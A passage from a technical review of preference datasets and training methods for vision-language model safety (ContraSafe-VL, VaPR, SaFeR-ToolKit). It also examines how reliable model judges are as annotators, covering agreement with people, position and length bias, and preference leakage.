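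Wu and colleagues also tried crops on their own data, keeping the loss but replacing the second image with a random crop covering 20% or 50% of the first. A refusal fits a crop of the rifle photograph less well than it fits the whole photograph, so this version still trains the model to use the image, but it gives the model no example where a different image makes the same question safe. In a third version, they dropped both the image pairs and the added loss.

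On Qwen2-VL, the only model tested in this experiment, the complete dataset gave a better balance between safety and over-refusal than all three alternatives, especially at high levels of safety. This is the best evidence that the edited images add a benefit beyond that of the loss. The results appear only in a plot, so the size of the benefit is hard to judge.

A bigger concern is that two of the three judges that voted on the training labels also evaluated the trained models. The judges were Qwen3.5-397B, Gemma-4-31B and SingGuard-8B. SingGuard then scored the trained models' safety, and Gemma counted their refusals.

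SingGuard influenced the training indirectly, by helping decide which image pairs entered the dataset and which image in each pair was unsafe. It did not choose the preferred answers. The trained model therefore learns most about dangers that the judges detect. If SingGuard and another judge both miss some kind of danger, it will tend to be absent from the image pairs, and SingGuard won't lower the model's score for it afterwards.

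The three votes are also less independent than they look. According to *SingGuard* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3.5-397B helped label SingGuard's training data. If Qwen3.5 and SingGuard share a mistake, they can outvote Gemma. Qwen3.5 also supplied the comparisons for the reward models, so its preferences affect the labels, the chosen answers and, through SingGuard, the final scores. *Preference Leakage* (2025) describes the general problem, in which judges favour models trained on data from a related model.

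SingGuard's ordinary errors are already large compared with the gaps in the table. Its F1 score is 0.79 on SPA-VL and 0.83 on BeaverTails-V. If it misses unsafe answers about as often as it raises false alarms, it misses about a fifth of the unsafe answers in SPA-VL. SingGuard helped to select the data for only one of the five datasets, which is a reason to think that its errors don't affect every trained model equally and so don't cancel out in the comparison. The *SingGuard* paper warns that its checks can't fully remove bias inherited from the models that labelled its data.

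Gemma's double role matters less for counting refusals, since recognising a refusal is much easier than judging whether an answer is harmful. A judge that had no part in building any of the five datasets would make the safety scores more reliable, and so would having people rate a few hundred answers without knowing which model wrote them.

### Over-refusal and the amount of data

Wu and colleagues measured over-refusal using harmless queries with sensitive pictures from the MOSSBench and VLSU test sets. VLSU's harmful queries also serve as one of the eight safety tests. The researchers report that ContraSafe-VL produced higher safety and fewer needless refusals than the alternatives on all three models, although the plots include only the alternatives for which they had results. Preference training of this kind can still make a model refuse more than it did before.

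They also trained Qwen2-VL on smaller parts of the preference data:

| Preference examples | Safety score | Over-refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 87.9 | 4.1 |
| 5,000 | 91.4 | 5.0 |
| 10,000 | 93.2 | 7.0 |
| 20,000 | 95.9 | 8.9 |
| 30,000 | 96.7 | 8.5 |
| 50,000 | 96.4 | 7.2 |
| 53,101 | 96.9 | 6.3 |

Nearly 90% of the gain in safety comes with the first 20,000 examples, while over-refusal more than doubles. After that, safety barely changes and over-refusal falls by almost a third. The model seems to learn first to refuse, and later to recognize when a refusal is unnecessary. SPA-VL showed a similar pattern, with the later samples mostly improving helpfulness.

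Each run goes through its data once, so runs with more data also train for more steps. Training for longer on the same 20,000 examples would show whether the model needs new examples or just more training. In the last two rows, adding only 6% more data lowered over-refusal by one percentage point, which looks more like random variation between runs than a real effect of those examples.

### How much the picture changes the rating

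To test whether the images matter, Wu and colleagues had a VLM rate the safety of queries from 1 to 5, first from the text alone and then with the image. Ratings of 1 to 3 count as unsafe.

| Queries | Text alone | With image | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPA-VL | 2.79 | 2.95 | +0.16 |
| BeaverTails-V | 1.96 | 2.17 | +0.21 |
| ContraSafe-VL pairs, safe image | 3.84 | 4.26 | +0.42 |
| ContraSafe-VL pairs, unsafe image | 3.84 | 2.51 | −1.33 |

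SPA-VL's questions already look unsafe without the image, and adding it makes little difference on average. The same is true of BeaverTails-V, even though Ji and colleagues had criticised SPA-VL on this point. But they measured how often models gave unsafe answers, and an image can make a model answer unsafely without making the question look more dangerous.

The table exaggerates the contrast in two ways. It splits ContraSafe-VL's queries by label but averages all of SPA-VL's together, so images that raise the rating and images that lower it can cancel out in SPA-VL. If ContraSafe-VL's pairs were averaged the same way, the change would be −0.46. Three judges had also filtered ContraSafe-VL to keep only pairs whose two versions got opposite labels, so a large gap was almost guaranteed. Even so, the image clearly matters more in ContraSafe-VL than in the other two datasets.

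The ratings also show a weakness in the text-only filter. Every question was supposed to look safe without its image, but the average rating was 3.84, and the lowest safe rating is 4, so at least 5% of the questions must have been rated unsafe. The true share is probably higher. The question about shooting people from a long distance could easily be one of them.

All of these measurements describe the dataset. The main results include no test that gives a trained model the same question with a safe and an unsafe image to see whether its answer changes. The test sets from Zhou and colleagues and *VSCBench* contain such contrasts, and Wu and colleagues cite both.

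### Changing the question as well

Pairing the same question with two images prevents a model from succeeding by judging the words alone, but it could still succeed by judging the image alone. A model that refuses whenever it detects a rifle would handle the shooting example correctly, yet it would also refuse to explain how to store the rifle safely. Wu and colleagues' additional queries may correct this, since they include safe questions and some use edited images, but the paper doesn't report how many pair a dangerous-looking image with a harmless question.

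*Guarding with Judgment* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by pairing each of two images with each of two requests. In one example, a photograph shows a frayed lifting sling. One request is about using it to lift something, which is dangerous, and the other is about using it in a lesson with no load, which is fine. Both requests are also paired with a second photograph, which shows a part of the sling without visible damage. To get all four cases right, a model has to use the image and the request together. The benchmark contains 123 of these sets of four and is far smaller than ContraSafe-VL. It tests models that screen requests and answers instead of models that answer users.

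He and colleagues also replace the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with four actions: allow, warn, review and refuse. If a user asks for the elevator and the picture shows a fire, the model should warn the user and explain how to get out, rather than give directions to the elevator or refuse to help. "Review" is for cases where the picture leaves something important unclear, such as an unreadable label on a fire extinguisher.

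People labelled these cases, and two annotators initially agreed on the action 85.5% of the time. Models were much worse at judging whether an image and a request are dangerous in combination. On a scale where 100 is perfect, a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL scored 6.0, and 52.7 after training on He and colleagues' data. The judges that labelled ContraSafe-VL's pairs made much the same kind of judgement. Two of them are far larger than this model and had only two labels to choose from, so they probably did much better, but only a comparison with human labels would show how much.

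## Editing a good answer into a bad one: VaPR and SaFeR-ToolKit

ContraSafe-VL keeps the question fixed and changes the picture, but the chosen and rejected answers still come from different models, as they do in SPA-VL. Such answers differ in length, tone and general quality as well as safety, and a model trained on them can learn any of these differences, such as the greater length of SPA-VL's chosen answers. A dataset builder can avoid this by taking one good answer and having a model introduce a single fault. The original becomes the chosen answer and the edited copy the rejected one, so the label is known from how the pair was made. CoProV2's prompt twins are similar, but the edit is to the prompt, so the two pictures can still differ in every respect.

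*VaPR* (Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2025) presents the most careful version of the method. Its dataset has 30,000 pairs and is meant to improve how VLMs count, locate and describe things in pictures. It is a general vision-language dataset, not a safety one, and its rejected answers are wrong but not dangerous.

### Turning four planes into six

VaPR starts from LLaVA-665K, a public collection of pictures with questions and reference answers. Wadhawan and colleagues removed unsuitable items, such as multiple-choice questions, and used keywords to sort the rest into ten types of task, including colour, counting and position. GPT-4o then received a question, its reference answer and an editing instruction for that type of task, but not the picture. The researchers consider language models more reliable with text than VLMs are with images, and an editor can make a true sentence false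 without seeing the picture.

In one pair, the question is how many planes are visible. The chosen answer says there are four planes, and the rejected answer is the same sentence with "six". For colours, GPT-4o is told to change only the colours, keep them realistic for the object and leave the wording otherwise very similar. The pipeline also bans the colours that GPT-4o has used most, updating the list every ten samples, because the trained model might otherwise simply learn to avoid those colours. For captions, GPT-4o first lists the details in the caption and then changes a random half to three quarters of them.

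Small edits concentrate the training on the fault. A language model's log-probability for an answer is a sum over its words, each conditional on the words before it. The words before the edit are identical in both halves, so they cancel in the DPO margin. If the effect on later words is small, what remains is roughly

$$\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\text{four})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{four})} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(\text{six})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{six})}\right]$$

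Suppose training raises the probability of "four" from 0.3 to 0.6 and lowers that of "six" from 0.1 to 0.02. The log-ratios are +0.69 and −1.61, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the margin is 0.23. A general shift towards longer or friendlier answers would leave the margin near zero.

### How much the two halves differ

Wadhawan and colleagues compared VaPR with four earlier synthetic datasets. A large proprietary model helped make the pairs in HA-DPO and POVID, while RLAIF-V and CSR use a model's own outputs. Edit distance is the number of words someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one response in a pair into the other. Length is in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

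| Dataset | Edit distance | Length gap | Edit distance, long answers | Length gap, long answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaPR | 6 | 3 | 19 | 8 |
| POVID | 30 | 16 | 53 | 27 |
| HA-DPO | 49 | 18 | 65 | 20 |
| RLAIF-V | 62 | 15 | 76 | 18 |
| CSR | 97 | 27 | 97 | 27 |

The last two columns are the fairer comparison, because CSR has only long answers (over 100 tokens) while VaPR has many short ones. In those columns, VaPR's pairs are still by far the closest.

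Three annotators, including some of the researchers, checked 500 pairs and judged 97% of the rejected answers to be properly wrong. If that rate holds for the whole dataset, about 900 pairs contain a failed edit. Some of the printed examples are borderline. One edit changes "pouring rain" to "light drizzle", and another changes night with a dark sky to twilight with a darkening sky.

### What the edited pairs taught

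On ten tests of visual understanding and reasoning, DPO on VaPR produced average relative gains of 6.5% for LLaVA-1.5, 4.0% for Qwen2-VL and 1.5% for Qwen2.5-VL. The 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5's average score rose by 2.3 points, and half of that came from one test in which GPT-4 judged open-ended answers. Qwen2.5-VL's average score at the same size rose by about half a point.

The rejected halves were necessary. When the researchers trained the models to imitate only the chosen answers, all ten scores fell for all six models. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL lost about eight points on average. These answers come from LLaVA's own training data, so LLaVA probably learned little from them, and they probably pulled the newer models towards an older style. The same answers improved the models when the researchers added the edited copies and switched to DPO.

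Before training, the models answered "yes" too often to yes-or-no questions. Afterwards, they tended to answer "no" more often than "yes" on NaturalBench, which pairs two questions with two similar images. Wadhawan and colleagues attribute the change to better perception, but some of it looks like a new bias toward "no".

Generating the data with GPT-4o cost about $300, or one cent per pair. When the open-weight model Qwen3-32B did the editing instead, models trained on its pairs performed 99% as well as those trained on GPT-4o's. But the researchers had left out captions and abstract reasoning questions, where Qwen3's edits were often inconsistent. Turning a bathroom into a kitchen, for example, also means turning the bathtub into an oven. If the bathtub stays, a model can identify the bad answer from the text alone. Edits to long chains of reasoning about safety are likely to have the same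 problem.

### Five ways to spoil a safety trace

It is hard to make a safe answer unsafe by changing one word, because a refusal and a set of instructions have almost nothing in common. *SaFeR-ToolKit* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces the fault mainly in the reasoning. Before each answer, its models write a reasoning trace divided into named steps called virtual tools. Each tool is a labelled passage of text, not an outside program, and has one job, such as checking what the picture shows, predicting harm or choosing how to refuse. The library has 60 tools, grouped into perception, reasoning and decision.

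Gemini-3.0-Pro wrote the good examples. It first classified the request and planned which tools to use and in what order, then followed the plan to write the trace and the answer. In one case, the picture shows a driver slumped over the steering wheel with a bottle, and the question is how best to enjoy a hot drink. In a good trace, the model describes the apparent drunk driving and identifies the risk that the picture adds to a harmless question. It then answers with a warning and some safe suggestions.

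To make bad examples, Gemini took 3,000 good ones and introduced an error into each, chosen at random from five types:

- **Omitted tool:** the trace lacks an essential step. For the driver, it might skip the prediction of harm and go straight to tips about cocoa.
- **Inappropriate tool:** the trace uses a tool that doesn't suit the task, so the analysis misses the risk.
- **Mismatched content:** the text under a tool's name does some other kind of analysis.
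- **False content:** a step contains invented or incorrect facts about the picture or the situation.
- **Broken chain:** consecutive steps don't follow from each other, and the response contradicts itself.

Xu and colleagues used these 3,000 edits to train a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, to write faulty traces and answers. This model then wrote the rejected half of each of the 18,654 preference pairs. The edits themselves do not appear in the preference data.

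The small model received only the picture and the question, so its outputs are not edits of the chosen halves, which Gemini wrote. The two halves of a pair can therefore differ in wording, length and quality, which is the problem that editing was meant to solve. The labels are also less certain, because a model trained on 3,000 bad examples may sometimes write a good trace, and Xu and colleagues describe no check that the rejected halves are worse. DPO treats the trace and the answer as one output, so if a faulty trace ends in a sensible refusal, training also makes that refusal less likely.

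### Safety, helpfulness and reasoning

Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL in three stages. The model first imitated 6,000 good examples, then trained on the preference pairs with DPO. In the last stage, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the model wrote four outputs for each new request, and training reinforced those that scored above the group's average. Another VLM, Qwen3-VL-32B, provided most of the score.

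GPT-5-mini judged the results on five safety test sets. The table shows the average percentage of outputs that received the top mark.

| Training | Safety, 3B | Helpfulness, 3B | Reasoning, 3B | Safety, 7B | Helpfulness, 7B | Reasoning, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.4 | 45.0 | 5.0 | 53.2 | 52.9 | 19.3 |
| SPA-VL | 62.4 | 49.5 | 22.2 | 63.0 | 51.2 | 22.3 |
| Imitation | 65.9 | 50.4 | 58.0 | 73.2 | 61.6 | 66.8 |
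| Imitation and DPO | 70.8 | 58.0 | 64.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 77.9 |
| Imitation and GRPO | 81.7 | 65.6 | 76.5 | 84.4 | 76.1 | 81.5 |
| All three stages | 84.4 | 71.1 | 78.9 | 86.3 | 80.8 | 85.3 |

The full method does very well, but the preference pairs account for only a small part of the safety gain. Adding DPO to imitation raised safety by 4.9 points for the smaller model and 3.8 for the larger one. About half of that increase came from the test set of *Multimodal Situational Safety*, where the picture determines whether a request is dangerous. When GRPO was also used, leaving out DPO lowered safety by only 2.7 and 1.9 points. It lowered helpfulness by about five points at both sizes, so the pairs seem to have improved the quality of the answers more than their safety. Xu and colleagues call the DPO stage essential, which overstates its effect on safety.

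The scoring favours answers that give specific reasons. A correct refusal without one gets 2 out of 3 for safety, so it counts as a failure in the table. After all three stages, the larger model's average mark was 2.62 on a scale from −3 to 3, against 2.61 for TIS, an older method that only imitates examples of safety reasoning. The gap was wider in the share of answers that got top marks, at 86.3% against 81.0%. General ability hardly changed. The average over five ordinary benchmarks rose from 58.7 to 59.2 for the smaller model and from 66.4 to 66.8 for the larger one.

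One ablation removed groups of tools from the imitation data for the smaller model. Without any tools, 40.1% of outputs got the top safety mark. This rose to 64.7% with reasoning and decision tools, and to 65.9% with perception tools too. The perception tools added surprisingly little for a method meant to make models check the picture, and helpfulness fell by three points with them. However, Qwen2.5-VL-32B wrote the answers for the reduced versions while the full version kept Gemini's, so the tools aren't the only difference.

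A second ablation, also with the smaller model, varied the GRPO reward. A basic reward for format, safety, helpfulness and task success raised safety from 70.8% to 82.3%. Adding rewards for both longer traces and accurate tool use raised safety to 84.4% and helpfulness from 62.7% to 71.1%. Rewarding accurate tool use without longer traces lowered helpfulness to 58.9%.

Neither ablation tests the rejected examples. Xu and colleagues did not train a model with one of the five error types removed, or compare the manufactured errors with mistakes the model makes on its own.

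### Whose mistakes are they?

That missing comparison matters because Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* that a model gains little from inserted errors, since these "do not originate from the model itself".

Suppose a model is shown an image of four planes and gives "three" a probability of 0.60, "four" 0.35 and "six" 0.01. Training on a pair that prefers "four" to "six" can lower the loss by cutting "six" to 0.001, which leaves "three" as the most likely answer. A pair that rejects "three" would target the model's mistake. Likewise, a model that complies with unsafe requests whenever a user claims to be a researcher may learn little from traces in which a tool has the wrong name.

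Errors that are too obvious may even harm training. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) report in *Dynamics-Aware Preference Optimization for Vision-Language Models* that trivially wrong answers can keep producing large, unhelpful gradients after their loss is close to zero.

The chosen answer can be just as unlikely to come from the model. DPO keeps the model close to its reference version, so it is hard to learn an answer that the reference would almost never write. *P$^2$-DPO* (2026) calls this "mathematically impossible" for an answer the reference would never generate. But a language model normally gives every word some probability, so in practice the learning is slow rather than impossible. *3D-Properties* (2024) tested DPO and got the best results when both answers came from the model being trained.

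The strongest evidence on safety comes from text. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train six language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on the same 10,000 prompts, changing only how they made the preference pairs. They measured how often jailbreak prompts produced a fully harmful answer. The average rate across the six models was 14% when both answers in each pair came from the model being trained, with a reward model picking the best and worst. The rate was 54% when GPT-4o's answer was always chosen and the model's own answer was always rejected.

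The two methods differ in how they label answers as well as in whose answers they use. The first inspects the answers, while the second rejects the model's own answer even when it is safe. A fairer comparison is with pairs that the reward model picked from the outputs of 11 models, which gave an attack rate of 22%. The model's own outputs still did better, but by eight points instead of 40. Labels may not explain all of the remaining gap. *InCo-DPO* (2025) also always preferred another model's answer to the trained model's own, but discarded pairs in which the other model's answer had the lower reward. Its results were still worse than with the model's own pairs.

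Matching surface features of the chosen and rejected answers did not solve the problem either. One model's attack rate was 51% when it was trained to prefer human-chosen answers to its own. The rate was 49% after Wang, Chen and colleagues matched the average lengths, and 60% after they removed stray formatting. Safety was best when a simple classifier could tell chosen from rejected answers moderately well. Near-perfect separation suggests an easy shortcut, and very poor separation suggests that the label carries little information. Controlling length alone is therefore not enough, but these results don't rule out VaPR's edits for safety, because those edits match far more than average length.

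SPA-VL got its safest model by training on answers from all 12 sources. This seems to conflict with these results, but SPA-VL never tested pairs in which both answers came from the model being trained.

VaPR directly compares edited pairs with natural ones and finds that editing works better. On the same 10,000 questions, Wadhawan and colleagues had each model write two answers and pick the better one, following an earlier method called SIMA. The edited pairs gave results 5 to 6% better for LLaVA and 3 to 4% better for Qwen2-VL. However, the self-made pairs were poor, because about 20% contained two identical answers, whose gradients cancel exactly, and the small VLMs were weak judges of their own work. The result shows that edited pairs beat badly chosen natural ones, but it is weaker evidence about natural pairs chosen by a good judge.

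SaFeR-ToolKit falls in between. Its rejected traces come from a model related to the ones being trained, and those models learn Gemini's style in the imitation stage, before DPO begins. GRPO, which uses the model's own outputs, raised safety by a further 13.6 points for the smaller model and 9.3 for the larger, far more than DPO did. That fits the objection to inserted errors, although GRPO also differs from DPO in its algorithm and in using a direct score from a judge. A cleaner test would keep Gemini's chosen traces and replace the rejected ones with the model's own worst outputs.

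Pairs made only from the model's own answers have a weakness too. If the model gives the wrong number in every answer, no pair contains the right one. Yang, Luo and colleagues therefore reverse the edit. The model writes an answer, and GPT-4V corrects its errors with as few changes as possible. The rejected answer then contains a real mistake, and the chosen answer differs mainly where the mistake was. Before DPO, the model is trained to imitate the corrections, so they are no longer unlike its own writing. With 4,800 samples, this cut LLaVA-1.5's hallucination rate on one benchmark by a further 13% compared with the previous best method, which used 16,000. For safety, the same approach would require unsafe answers from the model being trained, and the safer the model is, the more prompts it takes to get them.

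## How far model annotators can be trusted

A correction or label from GPT-4V helps only if GPT-4V interprets the image correctly and judges it much as people would. Most of the datasets so far rely on a model's judgement to pick the better item in a pair or to filter out bad pairs.

### Early tests of GPT-4V

*Multimodal Large Language Model is a Human-Aligned Annotator for Text-to-Image Generation* (Wu, Huang and Wei, 2024) describes the VisionPrefer dataset, for which GPT-4V scored four images for each of about 179,000 prompts. Each image was rated from 1 to 5 on prompt-following, beauty, fidelity (freedom from distortions such as malformed hands) and harmlessness. The scores yield 1.2 million comparisons.

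On two existing collections of human preferences, GPT-4V picked the same image as people about 70% of the time. People agreed with each other 65.3% of the time in one collection and 78.1% in the other. But both collections cover general preferences, and the paper gives no agreement figure for harmlessness.

Harmlessness rarely decided which image won. The researchers had filtered out unsafe prompts, and GPT-4V gave most images full marks for harmlessness. They also averaged the four scores with equal weight. An image with 1 for harmlessness and 5 for everything else averages 4.0, so it beats an image with 5 for harmlessness and 4, 3 and 3 for the rest, which averages 3.75.

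Even so, training on the harmlessness scores clearly reduced the share of images flagged as unsafe. Wu, Huang and Wei trained a reward model on VisionPrefer, used it to fine-tune Stable Diffusion, and generated 1,000 images from unsafe prompts. A detector flagged 4.4% of them, compared with 20.2% when the reward model had learned from only the other three scores. The detector appears to be Stable Diffusion's own safety checker, which matched human judgments on 59.0% of images in *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, so the true reduction in unsafe images is uncertain.

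In *VLFeedback*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4V to score answers about images for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics. It scored at least four answers to each of 82,400 instructions, which would have cost about $330 at $0.004 per instruction. Volunteers then compared 200 pairs of answers from the whole dataset and 200 from its red-teaming part, which contains prompts meant to provoke harmful answers.

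On the red-teaming pairs, GPT-4V agreed with people 71% of the time, and people agreed with each other 69% of the time. On the general pairs, both figures were 76%. With 200 pairs, each figure is uncertain by about six points, so GPT-4V agreed with people about as often as another volunteer would. The much higher agreement reported for SPA-VL's labels looks even more unusual compared with these rates.

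### Agreement on safety

Raw agreement can be misleading. If 90% of answers are safe, a judge that calls everything safe will agree with people 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side uses each label. He et al. compared Qwen3-VL-32B with human reviewers on 50 answers from SIUO, a test in which the image and the text are each harmless alone but dangerous together. The model and the reviewers agreed on the safety of 41 answers, or 82%. Chance agreement was about 54%, so kappa is (0.82 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.61.

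Agreement between model annotators and people varies a lot with the task. *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese* (2026) tested two automatic judges that rated the safety of answers in Japanese. Their kappa with people was only 0.20–0.30. Giving the judges reference answers raised it to 0.45–0.55, still well below the agreement between people.

| Source | Judge | Task | Agreement with people |
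|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | GPT-4V | Pick the better answer to a provocative prompt | 71% |
| He and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-32B | Decide whether an answer is safe | 82% (κ = 0.61) |
| *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* | Qwen3-VL-8B | Give a generated image one of four harm labels | 62% |
| *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* | Moderation API | Decide whether a generated image is safe | 89% |

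The judges did better on yes-or-no questions than on finer distinctions. The tasks and models differ too much for a strict comparison, but the *BeaverTails* crowdworkers showed the same pattern.

Model annotators can choose a winner when people see a tie. In *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026), people and three VLMs compared 60 pairs of generated images for how strongly they expressed a value. For 30 of the pairs, a majority of people answered "about the same", but a majority of the VLMs gave that answer for only 5. In the 30 pairs where most people chose an image, most of the VLMs chose the same one 22 times.

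A judge like this will pick winners in pairs that people would call ties. SPA-VL's rule of discarding ties can't remove these pairs, because the judge doesn't label them as ties. Asking a simpler question helped in *Whose Values Are Generated?*, where the automatic method's kappa with human reviewers was 0.65 when it only had to decide whether a value was present.

### Scores on benchmarks for judges

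Several benchmarks measure how often a model judge picks the answer or image that people consider better. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) contains 5,211 pairs of answers about images, including 1,008 on safety, and a judge that guessed would score 50%. Some of the safety questions test for bias, for example by asking whether a person in a photograph is rich or poor, when the correct answer is "unclear". Others test for toxicity by asking whether a meme is mean.

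| Judge | All pairs | Bias | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72.0 | 76.8 | 60.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.0 | 94.5 | 58.2 |
| GPT-4o | 71.5 | 74.8 | 58.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 90B | 62.4 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 11B | 52.4 | 20.9 | 50.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13B | 48.9 | 20.1 | 50.0 |

The two lowest scores for bias are worse than chance. A judge that scores 20% chooses the prejudiced answer four times out of five, so training on its labels would teach a model the same prejudice. On toxicity, LLaVA-1.5 did no better than chance. Wang and colleagues used a smaller version of it to classify LiVO's images, though blood and nudity are probably easier to recognise than a hateful joke.

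These models date from 2024. The safety questions have one-word answers, and judging those is very different from comparing a refusal with a page of dangerous instructions. Yasunaga and colleagues could not release the 500 meme questions because of the memes' licence, so the only safety questions in the public version of the benchmark are about bias.

VL-RewardBench, another benchmark from 2024, has 1,247 pairs on general instructions, hallucination and reasoning. GPT-4o scored 65.4% overall in the original paper. Skywork-VL-Reward, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, scored 73.0% in *Learning What Matters* (2026). *VL-RewardBench* (2024) reports that larger models judge better, while extra computation during judging helps only some models.

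The newer MMRB2 has 4,000 pairs, covering generated images, edited images, conversations that mix text and images, and reasoning. In *MJ1* (2026), a small model trained specifically for judging scored 77.0% on MMRB2, higher than Gemini 3 Pro. In *RubricRM* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 73.9% and 84.8% on three sets of generated images, including the one from MMRB2. According to *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (2026), the leading judges are still 10 to 25 points below human agreement on MMRB2.

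Judges have clearly improved, but neither VL-RewardBench nor MMRB2 has a separate safety part, so higher general scores are only indirect evidence that safety labels have improved too. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) describes an older benchmark, MJ-Bench, that does test judges of generated images on safety and social bias.

Flaws in images remain hard for VLMs to judge. In *ImagenWorld* (2026), a VLM's ratings of how well images matched their prompts correlated well with people's (0.70), but the VLM was too lenient about unreadable text and misaligned layouts. *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* (2026) tested model judges on edited images. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 74.3%, scoring 83.2% on whether an edit followed the instruction but only 44.6% on visual quality. Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 46.5%. A pipeline like ContraSafe-VL's, where a VLM checks the edits, could therefore accept clumsy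 edits that follow the instruction.

### Position and length

Some model judges favour whichever answer comes first. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine language models on 1,000 pairs of text answers. All nine showed some preference for the first answer, even though the prompt warned against it.

Randomising the order of the answers stops position bias from favouring one kind of answer, but it doesn't remove the wrong labels. If a judge can't decide on 20% of pairs and always picks the first answer in those cases, about half of those picks will be wrong, or about 10% of all labels. Judging each pair in both orders works better, because the judge's two verdicts conflict on the undecided pairs and the developer can discard them. SPA-VL did this, which doubled the number of calls to GPT-4V.

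Another remedy is to score each output separately, so that order can't affect the judgment, but the results are mixed. Wu, Huang and Wei found that GPT-4V agreed with people more when it scored images than when it ranked them. In *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026), however, Gemini 3 Flash agreed with people on 70.8% of MMRB2's image pairs when it compared the images directly and on only 36.6% when it scored them separately. Two images often get the same score, which leaves no winner. A second count, which probably leaves out ties, puts separate scoring at 62.1%.

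Swapping the order of the two answers doesn't correct for length bias, because a judge that is biased toward long answers will pick the longer one both times. Telling the judge to ignore length may not be enough either, since SPA-VL's chosen answers are longer than the rejected ones.

Li and colleagues also warn that GPT-4V may favour wordy answers. They did not measure this directly, but one experiment shows that GPT-4V's labels capture more than length. When they trained a VLM with DPO on pairs in which the longest answer always won, its score on a perception test fell from 1,439 to 1,334. Training on GPT-4V's labels instead raised the score to 1,540. With those labels, the model's answers on another test did get longer, from 22.3 to 27.3 words, but its hallucination score improved.

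### Preference for related models

In VLFeedback, GPT-4V was both the judge and one of the 12 models that wrote answers. It gave its own answers an average of 4.70 out of 5, while the next best model averaged 3.95. GPT-4V was probably the best of the 12, so the gap doesn't prove favouritism. To separate quality from favouritism, researchers need a second judge to rate the same answers.

*Preference Leakage* did this for text. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answered 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained copies of a small student model to imitate each teacher's answers, then had the teachers judge the students against each other. For each student, let $W$ be its win rate according to its own teacher and $\bar W$ the average of the win rates from its own teacher and the rival teacher. The preference leakage score for a pair of teachers is the average, over their two students,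 of

$$\frac{W - \bar W}{\bar W}$$

If each teacher gives its own student 60% of the wins and the rival's student 40%, then $\bar W$ is 50% and the score is 20%.

| Teachers | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The paper concludes that leakage is widespread, but every high score involves Gemini. GPT-4o and Llama may write too similarly for either judge to favor its own student. If so, leakage depends on how distinctive the teacher's style is as well as on which model trained the student.

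Leakage was greater when the teacher and judge were more closely related. The average leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6% when the same model was both teacher and judge, 8.9% when the judge was another model from the same series, and 2.8% when the judge came from an older series of the same family.

The way the student learns matters more for preference datasets. When the teachers only labelled pairs and the students trained with DPO, the leakage score fell to 5.2%. A dataset like SPA-VL, where the judge labels other models' answers, should therefore produce less leakage than one where the student imitates the judge's writing. Methods that start with imitation, such as SaFeR-ToolKit, are more exposed to leakage if the evaluator is related to the model that wrote the examples. In ContraSafe-VL, two of the judges that labelled the data also evaluated the trained models.

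The judges could not recognise their students' answers, with an accuracy of 53% at best. But a simple trained classifier identified which of three students had written an answer with 82.4% accuracy, so the students had picked up some of their teachers' style. In a later run, rewriting the answers to remove that style cut the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%.

The researchers also tested remedies on human-labelled pairs in which one answer came from a student model of GPT-4. They measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly favoured its student than wrongly favoured the other model. The difference was 17.8 with no remedy, 18.3 with a changed prompt, 15.6 with step-by-step reasoning and 18.7 with paraphrased answers. Only contextual calibration, which adjusts the judge's scores using a separate set of examples, reduced it substantially, to 7.3. Paraphrasing didn't help here, although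 removing style had helped in the other experiment, so style probably isn't the only cause.

All of this concerns text. Leakage was worse for subjective questions and for criteria such as fairness than for mathematics, which suggests that safety labels could be vulnerable to it.

### Refusing to label the worst material

A model may also decline to judge a pair because the content is too harmful. Even a low overall refusal rate can remove most of the severely harmful pairs from a dataset. If 500 of 10,000 pairs are severe, and the judge refuses 60% of these but only 1% of the others, it refuses 395 pairs, or about 4% of the dataset. Only 200 severe pairs are left, and their share falls from 5% to 2.1%.

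Dataset builders have found ways around refusals, such as SPA-VL's fallback to Gemini and ContraSafe-VL's open-weight models, but there is little evidence on how well they work. VisionPrefer's filter removed unsafe prompts before GPT-4V saw any images, which avoids most refusals but excludes the most harmful cases. The benchmarks don't provide this evidence either, since Yasunaga and colleagues left sexual and similar content for a later version.

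A judge will look more reliable than it is if researchers check its accuracy only on the pairs it did not refuse to label. To measure the problem, they would need to count refusals by category and have people label a sample of the refused pairs.

### Why three votes are worth fewer than two

A panel of judges can reduce the effect of individual biases, but it helps less when the judges make the same mistakes, as they often do. If three judges that are each right 80% of the time made their mistakes independently, the majority would be right 89.6% of the time.

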